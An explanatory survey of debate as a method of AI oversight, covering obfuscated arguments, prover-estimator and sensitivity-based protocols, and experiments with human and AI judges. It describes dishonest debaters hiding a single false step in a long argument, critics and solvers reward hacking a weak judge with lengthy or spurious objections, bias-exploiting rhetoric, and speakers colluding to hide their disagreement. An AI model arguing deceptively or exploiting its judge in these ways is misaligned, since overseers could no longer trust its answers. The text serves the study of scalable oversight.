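Suppose a speaker has to defend a false claim, F. It picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first half of the argument is wrong. If A is true, the second half is wrong, because a true statement can't imply a false one. So exactly one half is wrong, but a rival who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The speaker can split each half again in a similar way. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 parts, and exactly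 one of them is false.

Both speakers may know that F is false, but neither knows where the mistake is. The rival can only challenge a part at random, and finds the false one in one debate out of 1,024. In the other 1,023, the judge checks a true statement and the claim stands.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest speaker may need 1,024 parts to justify a true claim. A dishonest rival can then insist that one of the parts must be wrong without saying which. The judge learns almost nothing from checking one part, because it is certain to be true if the speaker is honest and still 99.9% likely to be true if the speaker is lying.

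In Lipman's model, anyone who knew that a claim was false also knew which evidence would refute it. Here a speaker can know that a claim is false, want to refute it and still have a turn, but be unable to find the false part, so the claim stands. The 2018 debate proposal avoided this problem only by assuming that speakers had unlimited computing power and could always find the false part.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest speaker can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. To know which half to attack, the rival would have to be able to factor the number. A judge might learn to reject this particular argument, since searching for factors is obviously harder than running the test. Barnes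 and Christiano were more worried about the physics puzzles in their debates between people. They thought they could build a hard-to-spot dishonest argument for every puzzle they had studied. The honest arguments were also long and fragile, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest speaker.

A reader suggested that the honest speaker could start a debate about whether the argument looked suspicious. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and the expert may be unable to break that experience into steps a judge can check.

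Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it whenever its conclusion was wrong. An argument can meet this test by being small enough to search, or by being robust, so that its conclusion is right unless many of its parts are wrong. Later protocols require speakers to make arguments that are robust.

### Writing the whole argument down

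One way to avoid obfuscation is to stop splitting claims during the debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a speaker must write out its full argument in steps a person could check. The rival searches the steps for a mistake, and the judge needs to make only a fixed number of judgments, however long the argument is.

An AI that wrote a large piece of software would have to document every part in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance, which may be impossible in practice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument that a person can judge may be far too long for an AI to write, even if the version that an AI can judge is short. If each claim needs ten subclaims and the argument is ten levels deep, it has ten billion claims at the lowest level.

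### A rival who only has to be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to splitting claims but give the rival an easier task. One speaker, the *prover*, defends an answer. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, not which part is wrong. They compare this to code review, where a reviewer who can't find a bug may still know where bugs are likely and can ask for more tests.

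The debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and an agreed rule determines whether the claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
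5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. After the last split, the judge decides the small claim that remains. Her ruling takes the place of the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If the estimator first gives a claim a probability of 90%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%, a prover who said 90% was too high gains an average of 0.3 times that round's multiplier. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if an answer drawn at random according to the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer.

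Now suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold, and nobody knows which one is false. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each a 10% chance of being false. This fits its earlier view that the whole claim is false, so the prover has gained nothing so far. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether the estimated 90% chance that it is true is too high or too low. If the prover says "too low", it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the other case, so on average it gains nothing.

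This reverses default acceptance, because the prover gets little for a claim unless it can show that the estimator's doubts are mistaken.

### Why a true argument must be stable

The estimator can use the same doubts against the truth. Suppose all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest estimator can still say that exactly one is false, which gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole claim no chance. The honest prover can pick any subclaim and show that 90% was too low, but this gains the prover only 0.1, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the whole claim.

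Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% error in each can completely reverse the conclusion.

Arguments that draw on many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose the dam counts as sound if most of 99 inspection reports are correct and find it sound, and 66 reports find it sound. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. To make the conclusion look certainly false, an estimator would have to misstate the probability that some report is correct by at least 17/66, or about 0.26. So ρ is about 4, even though there are 99 subclaims.

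The multipliers make lying unprofitable by raising the stakes by a factor of ρ in each round. Take ρ = 4 and a debate with a single split. The starting payment is 1/16, the round with the split has a multiplier of 1/4, and the judge's ruling counts in full. Suppose the prover is right, and the estimator says it is certainly wrong. This lie saves the estimator 1/16. It then has to give probabilities for the subclaims:

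- If it gives accurate ones, it contradicts its first statement and loses 1/4.
- If it stays consistent with its first statement, it must be wrong about some subclaim by at least 25 percentage points. The prover chooses that subclaim, and the judge's ruling costs the estimator at least 1/4.

Mixing the two doesn't help, so the estimator does best to tell the truth from the start.

If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, then with d rounds of splitting it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, however powerful. But for any strategy a dishonest prover might use, some estimator with not much more computing power can limit its average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly.

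The second guarantee doesn't need stability, so the protocol is safe to use with unstable arguments but may be useless for them. A prover whose only arguments are unstable loses even when it is right. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check such proofs separately.

The result also assumes that the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator adapts to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium), because the estimator's strategy depends on the prover's. The prover then answers nearly all questions correctly if nearly all of them have stable arguments that it can find, but a correct answer is not guaranteed for any particular question. The bound on the estimator's computing needs contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

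The protocol dates from 2025. Its original definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which the 2026 version corrects.

### Choosing what to check by lot

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* keeps the stability condition but replaces the estimator with a challenger who picks subclaims at random. The inspection example shows why this can work. The proposer says that 66 of the 99 reports support its claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random therefore has a chance of at least 17 in 66, or about 26%, of finding a mistake, even without knowing which reports the proposer is wrong about.

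If the proposer had said that only 50 reports supported the claim, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion, and the challenger might have only a 2% chance of finding it.

*Fractional block sensitivity* extends this reasoning to any way of combining subclaims. It assigns each subclaim a weight so that, whenever reversing all the answers in any set of subclaims would reverse the conclusion, the weights in that set add up to at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition.

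| Argument | Changes that reverse the conclusion | Best weights | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 reports support the claim, and the majority decides | any 17 of the 66 | 1/17 for each of the 66 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 reports support the claim, and the majority decides | any one of the 50 | 1 for each of the 50 | 50 |
| Ten subclaims must all be true | any one of the ten | 1 for each of the ten | 10 |

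If the proposer's conclusion is wrong, the subclaims it answered wrongly form one of these sets, so their weights add up to at least 1. A challenger who picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight therefore finds a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. This ρ is also the smallest number for which the argument is ρ-stable, so both protocols work for the same kinds of argument.

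The full debate has these steps:

1. The proposer answers the question.
2. It splits its claim into subclaims and answers each one. If these answers don't imply the claim under a rule agreed in advance, it loses.
3. The challenger calculates the argument's sensitivity. If this is above an agreed limit, ρ, the proposer loses.
4. Otherwise the challenger draws one subclaim at random, using the weights, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
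5. After d splits, the judge answers the small question that remains. The proposer wins if its answer matches hers.

If the first answer is wrong, then at each split the debate moves to another wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d splits, the proposer therefore loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three splits, that probability is at least 1/64.

An honest proposer who can find suitable arguments never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the answer the first time the proposer loses. After 191 debates, she has at least a 95% chance of catching a false answer and has made at most 191 small judgments. If each split has 99 subclaims, the full argument has 970,299 parts at its lowest level.

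### Why honesty is best on every question

A *dominant strategy* does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. A proposer who gives the right answer and supports it properly wins every debate, so no lie can do better. If the proposer's answer is wrong, a challenger who follows the weights is nearly certain to catch it over enough debates, whatever the proposer tries. Neither speaker needs to predict the other's strategy.

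This holds for each question, not just on average. The challenger only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, and doesn't need to know which of them are true.

However, the honest proposer wins only if it can find an argument with low enough sensitivity and knows the answers to the argument's subclaims. If every argument for a true claim is too sensitive, the honest proposer loses at step 3.

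A deep argument can take many debates to check even if its sensitivity is low at each split. The argument for F splits each claim into two necessary halves, so its sensitivity is only 2 at each split and it could pass step 3 every time. But after ten splits the challenger might find the false part only once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, debates, as before. Obfuscated arguments are therefore no easier to refute in any one debate, but the judge can now work out how many debates a claim must survive before she should believe it.

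### No much cheaper way to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no protocol can do much better with the same access to human judgment. If an argument has d levels and each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any checker needs on the order of ρ^d human judgments. This holds even if the checker has an honest assistant, sees the whole argument at once, and chooses each question after hearing the previous answers.

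To see why, suppose the checker asks m small questions when everything in the argument is true. The proof shows that some set of answers at the bottom of the argument would reverse the conclusion if they were wrong, and that the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of looking at even one of them. If exactly those answers were wrong, the checker would usually see the same thing as when everything was true. To be right 95% of the time in both cases, it must ask at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4 and three splits, that is 58 questions, compared with 191 in the protocol.

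The proof assumes that the small questions are all different and that the only way to find out what a person would say is to ask. Computer scientists have found much more powerful ways to check a computation, which use the details of how it works. These methods seem implausible for human judgment, because they would require something like the judge's source code.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) has a single AI system prove its answer to the judge, without a rival. The method works if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgments were wrong, or if the judgments follow a suitable algebraic pattern. It also requires the whole computation to be fixed in advance, whereas debaters can work out how to split each claim when they reach it.

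### How little the judge has to read

The judge needs many debates when nobody can find the mistake, but she has to read very little if the rival can always find it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate and its question she must read.

Suppose one speaker writes down the result of every step in a long computation. Each step combines two earlier bits into a new one. The other speaker points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge reads that step's location, result and two inputs. Identifying one step among about a million takes 20 bits, so she reads 23 bits. For about a trillion steps, she would read 43.

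The computation can also be the judge's own procedure for deciding a debate. One speaker then carries out the procedure for her, and the other points out any mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that, for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits she must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

They say the judge would read around 20 bits for a question a million bits long. This is close to the minimum for any question whose answer depends on all million bits, though the number also depends on the length of the judge's procedure. More importantly, the proof assumes speakers with unlimited computing power, so the rival always finds a mistake if there is one. They leave open whether the judge could read so little if the speakers had realistic limits, which is when obfuscated arguments become a problem.

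### Learning what persuades the judge

The results so far describe speakers who already play well, but an AI system in training also has to learn how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this as a long series of debates. The speakers know a list of ways the judge might decide, but not which one she uses. They hear her verdict after each debate but are never told the true answer. The aim is for the proposer to give as few wrong answers as possible.

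If the responder cares only about how many debates it might lose in the worst case, it has no reason to object to anything. In the worst case, the proposer is always right and argues perfectly, so the responder loses whatever it says.

Lechner and colleagues give an example with a single yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. With the first argument, the judge reaches the truth whatever the responder says. With the second, the responder decides the verdict. If the responder always agrees with the proposer, then one time in four the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, wins, and repeats its mistake forever. If the responder always objects instead, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose not counting the responder's losses in debates it could not have won. Its remaining losses are its *regret*, and the two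 speakers' total regret is an upper limit on the number of wrong answers.

Even then, opponents may learn badly. In another example, speakers who minimise their worst-case regret can still answer half the questions wrongly, whereas two who cooperate make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that training systems to cooperate might be promising. But their result for cooperating speakers assumes that both want the right answer, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary, and a developer who can't recognise right answers can't directly reward speakers for wanting them.

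The speakers can make more mistakes when the judge makes mistakes. In one case, cooperating speakers make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face, if the judge's verdicts are always correct. If she gives 100 wrong verdicts on average, no strategy guarantees them fewer than 150 mistakes.

More generally, let d now stand for the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating speakers with a fixed strategy can guarantee when the judge is perfect. Lechner and colleagues call this the *debate learning dimension*. They show that k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. If a learner instead sees the correct answers apart from k errors, the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to k alone. Over a long series of debates, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could therefore train a system that is wrong much more often.

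### When small models tried it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in a version of prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover defended one answer and split its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gave probabilities. In place of a human judge, a stronger language model checked the final subclaim several times and went with the majority verdict.

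Both speakers started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. In each of up to 100 training steps, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger model's verdicts. They adjusted the prover only every fifth step, using its rewards from the debates. This gave the estimator time to adapt to each version of the prover, following a recommendation from the theory.

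Neither speaker learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior barely changed during training. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear progress either, although the largest took four days to train for 120 steps. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each subclaim a probability close to 50%.

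Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can teach. They say the models' small size is not the only explanation, but their results can't establish this. A prover that barely changes hasn't learned any strategy, dishonest or otherwise. The models were far weaker than the systems people would want to oversee through debate, the rewards were noisy, and the debates were short. Guan and Hou also didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they accept that they haven't refuted the protocol.

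The theorems remain valid, but they assume abilities that these models lacked. A prover that can't write relevant subclaims can't offer a stable argument, so the guarantee for honest provers doesn't apply to it. The guarantee against dishonest provers is only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their paper on the estimator that nobody could run this procedure, because finding the true answers would take far too much computing power. Only experiments can show whether ordinary training can find a good estimator.

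A developer should at least be able to notice this kind of failure. In the theory, an honest prover with stable arguments earns a known minimum on average, so a prover that keeps earning less has not learned to argue honestly and well.

The sensitivity-based protocol would remove part of the difficulty, because the challenger follows a formula instead of learning to estimate probabilities. The proposer would still have to learn to split claims well, and training might give it little feedback. For example, with ρ = 4 and three splits, a proposer who lies in every debate might lose only one debate in 64.

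## Experiments with human and AI judges

Guan and Hou's small models barely learned to debate, so their experiment couldn't show how a judge copes with skilled debaters. Other researchers have used models that already argue well and measured how often the judge reaches the right answer.

Experiments with human and AI judges usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears a single AI adviser. Researchers often assign the adviser's position at random, so it argues for the wrong answer about half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary training, in which a person rates one system's work and no rival criticises it.

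Before 2025, debate did best when the speakers could read a story that the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two people debate and 74% of the time after hearing only one person. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that more persuasive AI speakers made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, where the judge hears only one speaker.

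### Strong opinions about COVID-19

Judges often have opinions before a debate starts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States to judge whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true, such as whether the coronavirus puts pregnant women at greater risk of severe illness. Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19. The other half, whom the researchers call sceptical, believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

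Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them after each round. The speakers had web sources supporting both answers, including misinformation, while the judge relied on what they chose to cite. Each format produced 448 usable sessions:

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
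| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges (15 points) than for sceptical judges (5 points), but only because the single adviser misled mainstream judges more. The 5-point advantage was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two groups.

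When a wrong adviser contradicted a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge gave in about half the time. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions but only 9% of debates.

In a debate, a rival could always answer false arguments, but it rarely showed that they were faulty. Two AI raters looked for various kinds of persuasion in the transcripts. Both found conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates, and attempts to expose a fallacy or inconsistency in only 7% to 8%. So the judges mostly weighed one collection of sources against another, like Froeb and Kobayashi's jury, and seldom saw a refutation in Lipman's sense.

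Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives and the truth. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, whereas consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

The comparison somewhat favoured debate. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps better, although their accuracy before the debates was only about two points higher.

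Rahman and colleagues repeated the test with AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people were. When the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of one of the human judges, it was right 78.5% of the time if the speakers knew about this persona and 77.3% if they didn't. The researchers also tested AI judges on claims about climate change. Again, a confident adviser who was wrong sharply lowered the judges' accuracy, while debate gave steadier results. GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on whether the speaker with the right answer went first.

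### Speakers with no private evidence

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. They had no documents that the judge lacked, so their only advantage was that they knew more about such subjects and could argue better.

The study had 507 human participants, each of whom judged one case. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The debate was about a specific question, such as what US policy on these aircraft did in the 1970s. It restricted an existing market, but someone who believes the aircraft never existed will probably think it dealt with exploratory research.

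Judges answered 41.3% of these questions correctly before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant improvement. In the consultancy group, where judges heard from a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because that group started ten points higher, the two groups finished only nine points apart.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something about the wider topic. After the debate, they asked a separate group a different question on the same topic. This group got 58.4% right, which was not significantly better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence that the benefit carries over.

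The judges could check little for themselves, and the format limited how much the speakers could check for them. In each of three rounds, both speakers gave statements of at most 100 words at the same time. A speaker could therefore answer a false claim from the first two rounds but not one from the last.

The AI judges had less to learn:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
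| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The larger models probably knew many of the answers from training, and they were right more often than people even when debate lowered their accuracy.

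Carro and colleagues told some of the models to hold a false general belief, to put them in a position more like that of the human judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 3.5% before the debate to 20.2% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its assigned view may just have been following the first half of its instructions.

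### Several judges instead of one

Combining the votes of several people worked well. When Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Panels of AI judges tended to conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25% of judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. Judges with the right general belief gave up a correct minority view 26% of the time, while judges with the wrong belief gave up an incorrect one 18% of the time. Requiring a consensus lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

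Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. These judges also had different personas, so the improvement might come from either source of diversity. The judges followed the majority even though they had no reputation to protect, unlike Ottaviani and Sørensen's engineers, who copied each other to protect theirs.

### Judges who check and judges who summarise

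A judge can have all the evidence and still be unable to tell whether an answer is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this situation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI system, the proposer, solves the problem and defends its solution. A critic, a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic.

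They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", gets a score that combines the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it with the share of such verdicts that are right. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. A judge that approves everything scores badly, even if most solutions are correct.

| Task | Speakers | Judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
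|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +0.140 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +0.014 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.002 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +0.140 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +0.157 |

The three large improvements correspond to a rise in plain accuracy of about 8 points on code and 11 on logic. They came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, for instance because the critic found an input on which a program failed. The judges did not reject noticeably more correct solutions.

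Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's points instead of just reporting them. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate failed. The critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less checking once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more, or whether both just reflect how capable the models are.

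The team later added three pairings on mathematics and described the pattern as a capability threshold that differs between subjects. The gpt-oss judge was below the threshold on code but seemed to be above it on mathematics, because adding a critic helped. Its macro-F1 on mathematics was 0.75 with the solution alone, 0.68 when it also read the proposer's defence, and 0.75 again with a critic added. The defence had misled the judge, and the critic only corrected for that. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, did better with the solution alone (0.63) than with a debate (0.58). Only the largest Qwen pairing did better with a debate than with either the solution alone or the defence without a critic.

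A judge can also trust the critic too much. For the largest Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, meaning the share of cases it classified correctly, was about 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on harder problems, which explains part of this gap, but the gap also suggests that the judge often adopts the critic's opinion without much checking.

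The judges did about as well with the solution and one critique as they did after both speakers had also exchanged rebuttals. Rebuttals may still help against a dishonest critic, since the critic here was free to agree with the proposer and had no reason to mislead anybody.

Both speakers can also be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako tried a format in which two AI systems each proposed and defended a solution to a coding problem. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right only 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time under consultancy. The judge apparently concluded that one of the two must be right because both sounded confident and answered each other's objections. Barnes and colleagues had told their judges to assume something similar, and this result suggests that the assumption can lead to wrong verdicts.

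### Arguments designed to exploit the judge

A speaker may win because of how it argues rather than what it can prove. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. The speakers knew the story, and each accused a different suspect. The judges hadn't read the story and earned a bonus for naming the true culprit.

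Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments in each of four ways:

- Anchoring changed where the speaker brought in facts it had already introduced, to exploit people's tendency to stick with what they heard first.
- Verbosity made the arguments longer and added a supporting reason.
- Fallacies included false dilemmas and hasty generalisations.
- Jargon replaced plain words with professional-sounding ones.

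They did this sometimes for the side accusing the culprit and sometimes for the side accusing an innocent suspect, which gave them 64 altered debates in addition to four unaltered ones. Each of the 369 people in the final analysis judged one debate. On average, the changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

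The design probably overstates how well such tricks would work in a real debate. Liu and colleagues altered one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the rival never pointed out the fallacy or asked what the jargon meant, though debate relies on rivals to expose such things. The researchers also tested people only on altered debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. And a judge swayed by the longer speech might reasonably be responding to the extra reason in it.

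On the other hand, a debater in training would face an opponent that keeps looking for new tricks. Even a trick that helps true and false claims equally spoils the training signal, because training then rewards a model for using the trick whether or not its answer is right.

### Training against a judge that can be fooled

Only training shows what happens when a model keeps searching for the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on difficult mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge determines the model's reward. *Reward hacking* means earning more reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

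The model in training was in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, another copy of the model criticised the solution before the vote. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's, so their interests were opposed.

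The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the right answer, which Kenton and colleagues used only to measure the results. In the ordinary version, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's votes became less closely related to whether the answer was correct. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept most of what it had learned.

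The solver's best accuracy was 72.6% in the ordinary version and 74.7% with debate. A solver trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but keeping it as training continues matters, because a developer who can't recognise correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The debate version also learned more slowly. Kenton and colleagues cut its learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training might therefore explain some of the delay in reward hacking, but it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

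Training against an even weaker judge led to faster reward hacking. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this, so an extra speech can matter in training even though it made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests of finished models. In other runs, prompts made the model misaligned at the start. Training still improved its accuracy under both methods, and accuracy again peaked higher with debate.

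In early runs, the critic cheated despite having a rival. It wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate because their length impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. But a short limit also keeps an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

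They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They suspect that the task was too easy for the model at the start. Wells and colleagues had weakened the model for that reason, by shortening its private reasoning.

The judge can also give too little weight to a good critique. When Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic to persuade the judge, the critic improved only slowly. They suggest the judge may have been too inconsistent and too stubborn.

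### Asking speakers to find their disagreement

Another way to deal with persuasive speakers is to have them work together instead of trying to win. In standard debate, each speaker tries to convince the judge of a fixed position. A method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 borrows from human mediation and instead asks the speakers to identify together where they disagree and examine the evidence for each conflicting claim. They then either reach agreement or isolate the "crux", the specific disagreement that prevents it. Non-expert AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

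The crux plays much the same role as a challenged claim under Christiano's rule. Under that rule, however, a speaker picks the claim it expects its rival to lose, while the cooperating speakers look for the crux because they are instructed to.

That makes the result less relevant to systems that may not follow instructions honestly. If both speakers wanted the judge to accept the same falsehood, they could agree on it and report no crux, just as the owner and the hotel keeper could agree to call a failing dam sound. The finding does suggest that telling current models to win leads them to hide information a judge could use.

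### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an improvement. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges scored ten points higher with debate than with consultancy, but only seven points higher than their own initial beliefs. One judge on the mathematics problems did better with debate than with a persuasive adviser, but no better than with no help. Consultancy is a weak baseline when the adviser has to argue for a falsehood half the time.

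Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between the speakers and the judge is moderate, since a judge that already knows the answer has little to gain and a very weak judge can't follow the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma fit this pattern. People fit it less clearly, because they benefited even though their gap with Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably the largest. Carro and colleagues call the explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap alone.

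The designs also differ in ways that matter to the theory:

| Experiment | What the speakers had that the judge lacked | How the speakers got their positions | When they spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | web sources | the researchers assigned them | in turn |
| Carro and colleagues | general knowledge and skill | the researchers assigned them | at the same time |
| Elasky and colleagues | skill at checking solutions, in some pairings | the speakers chose | the critic reacted to the solution, then both spoke at the same time |
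| Liu and colleagues | the full story | the researchers assigned them | in turn |
| Kenton and colleagues | greater skill, once trained | the solver chose an answer and the critic gained by opposing it | in turn |

When researchers assign the positions, one speaker has to defend a falsehood, however easily the other can refute it. Such an experiment measures whether the judge can spot the false side, but not the main effect in Lipman's model, in which the dam's owner tells the truth because he expects his rival to refute a lie. Of these five experiments, only Kenton and colleagues' let a speaker learn from losing that a different answer would have served it better.

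None of the five experiments required judges to believe every claim that a rival had failed to refute. The judges were free to distrust both speakers or to trust the better talker, so the results provide little evidence about how well that rule works.

None of these studies held the same debates both in turn and simultaneously. GPT-4o was sensitive to who went first, and an extra reply helped in Kenton and colleagues' training. Both results suggest that the speaking schedule matters, but neither shows whether a speaker refutes a claim more effectively after hearing it, as the defendant does in Lipman's damages case.

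All five experiments also had two debaters, even when several judges heard them, so none of them tested Sornwanee's prediction that adding a third speaker can make every speaker lie when two would both have been honest. A test would need three debaters who choose their own answers, as Sornwanee's speakers do, instead of being assigned positions.
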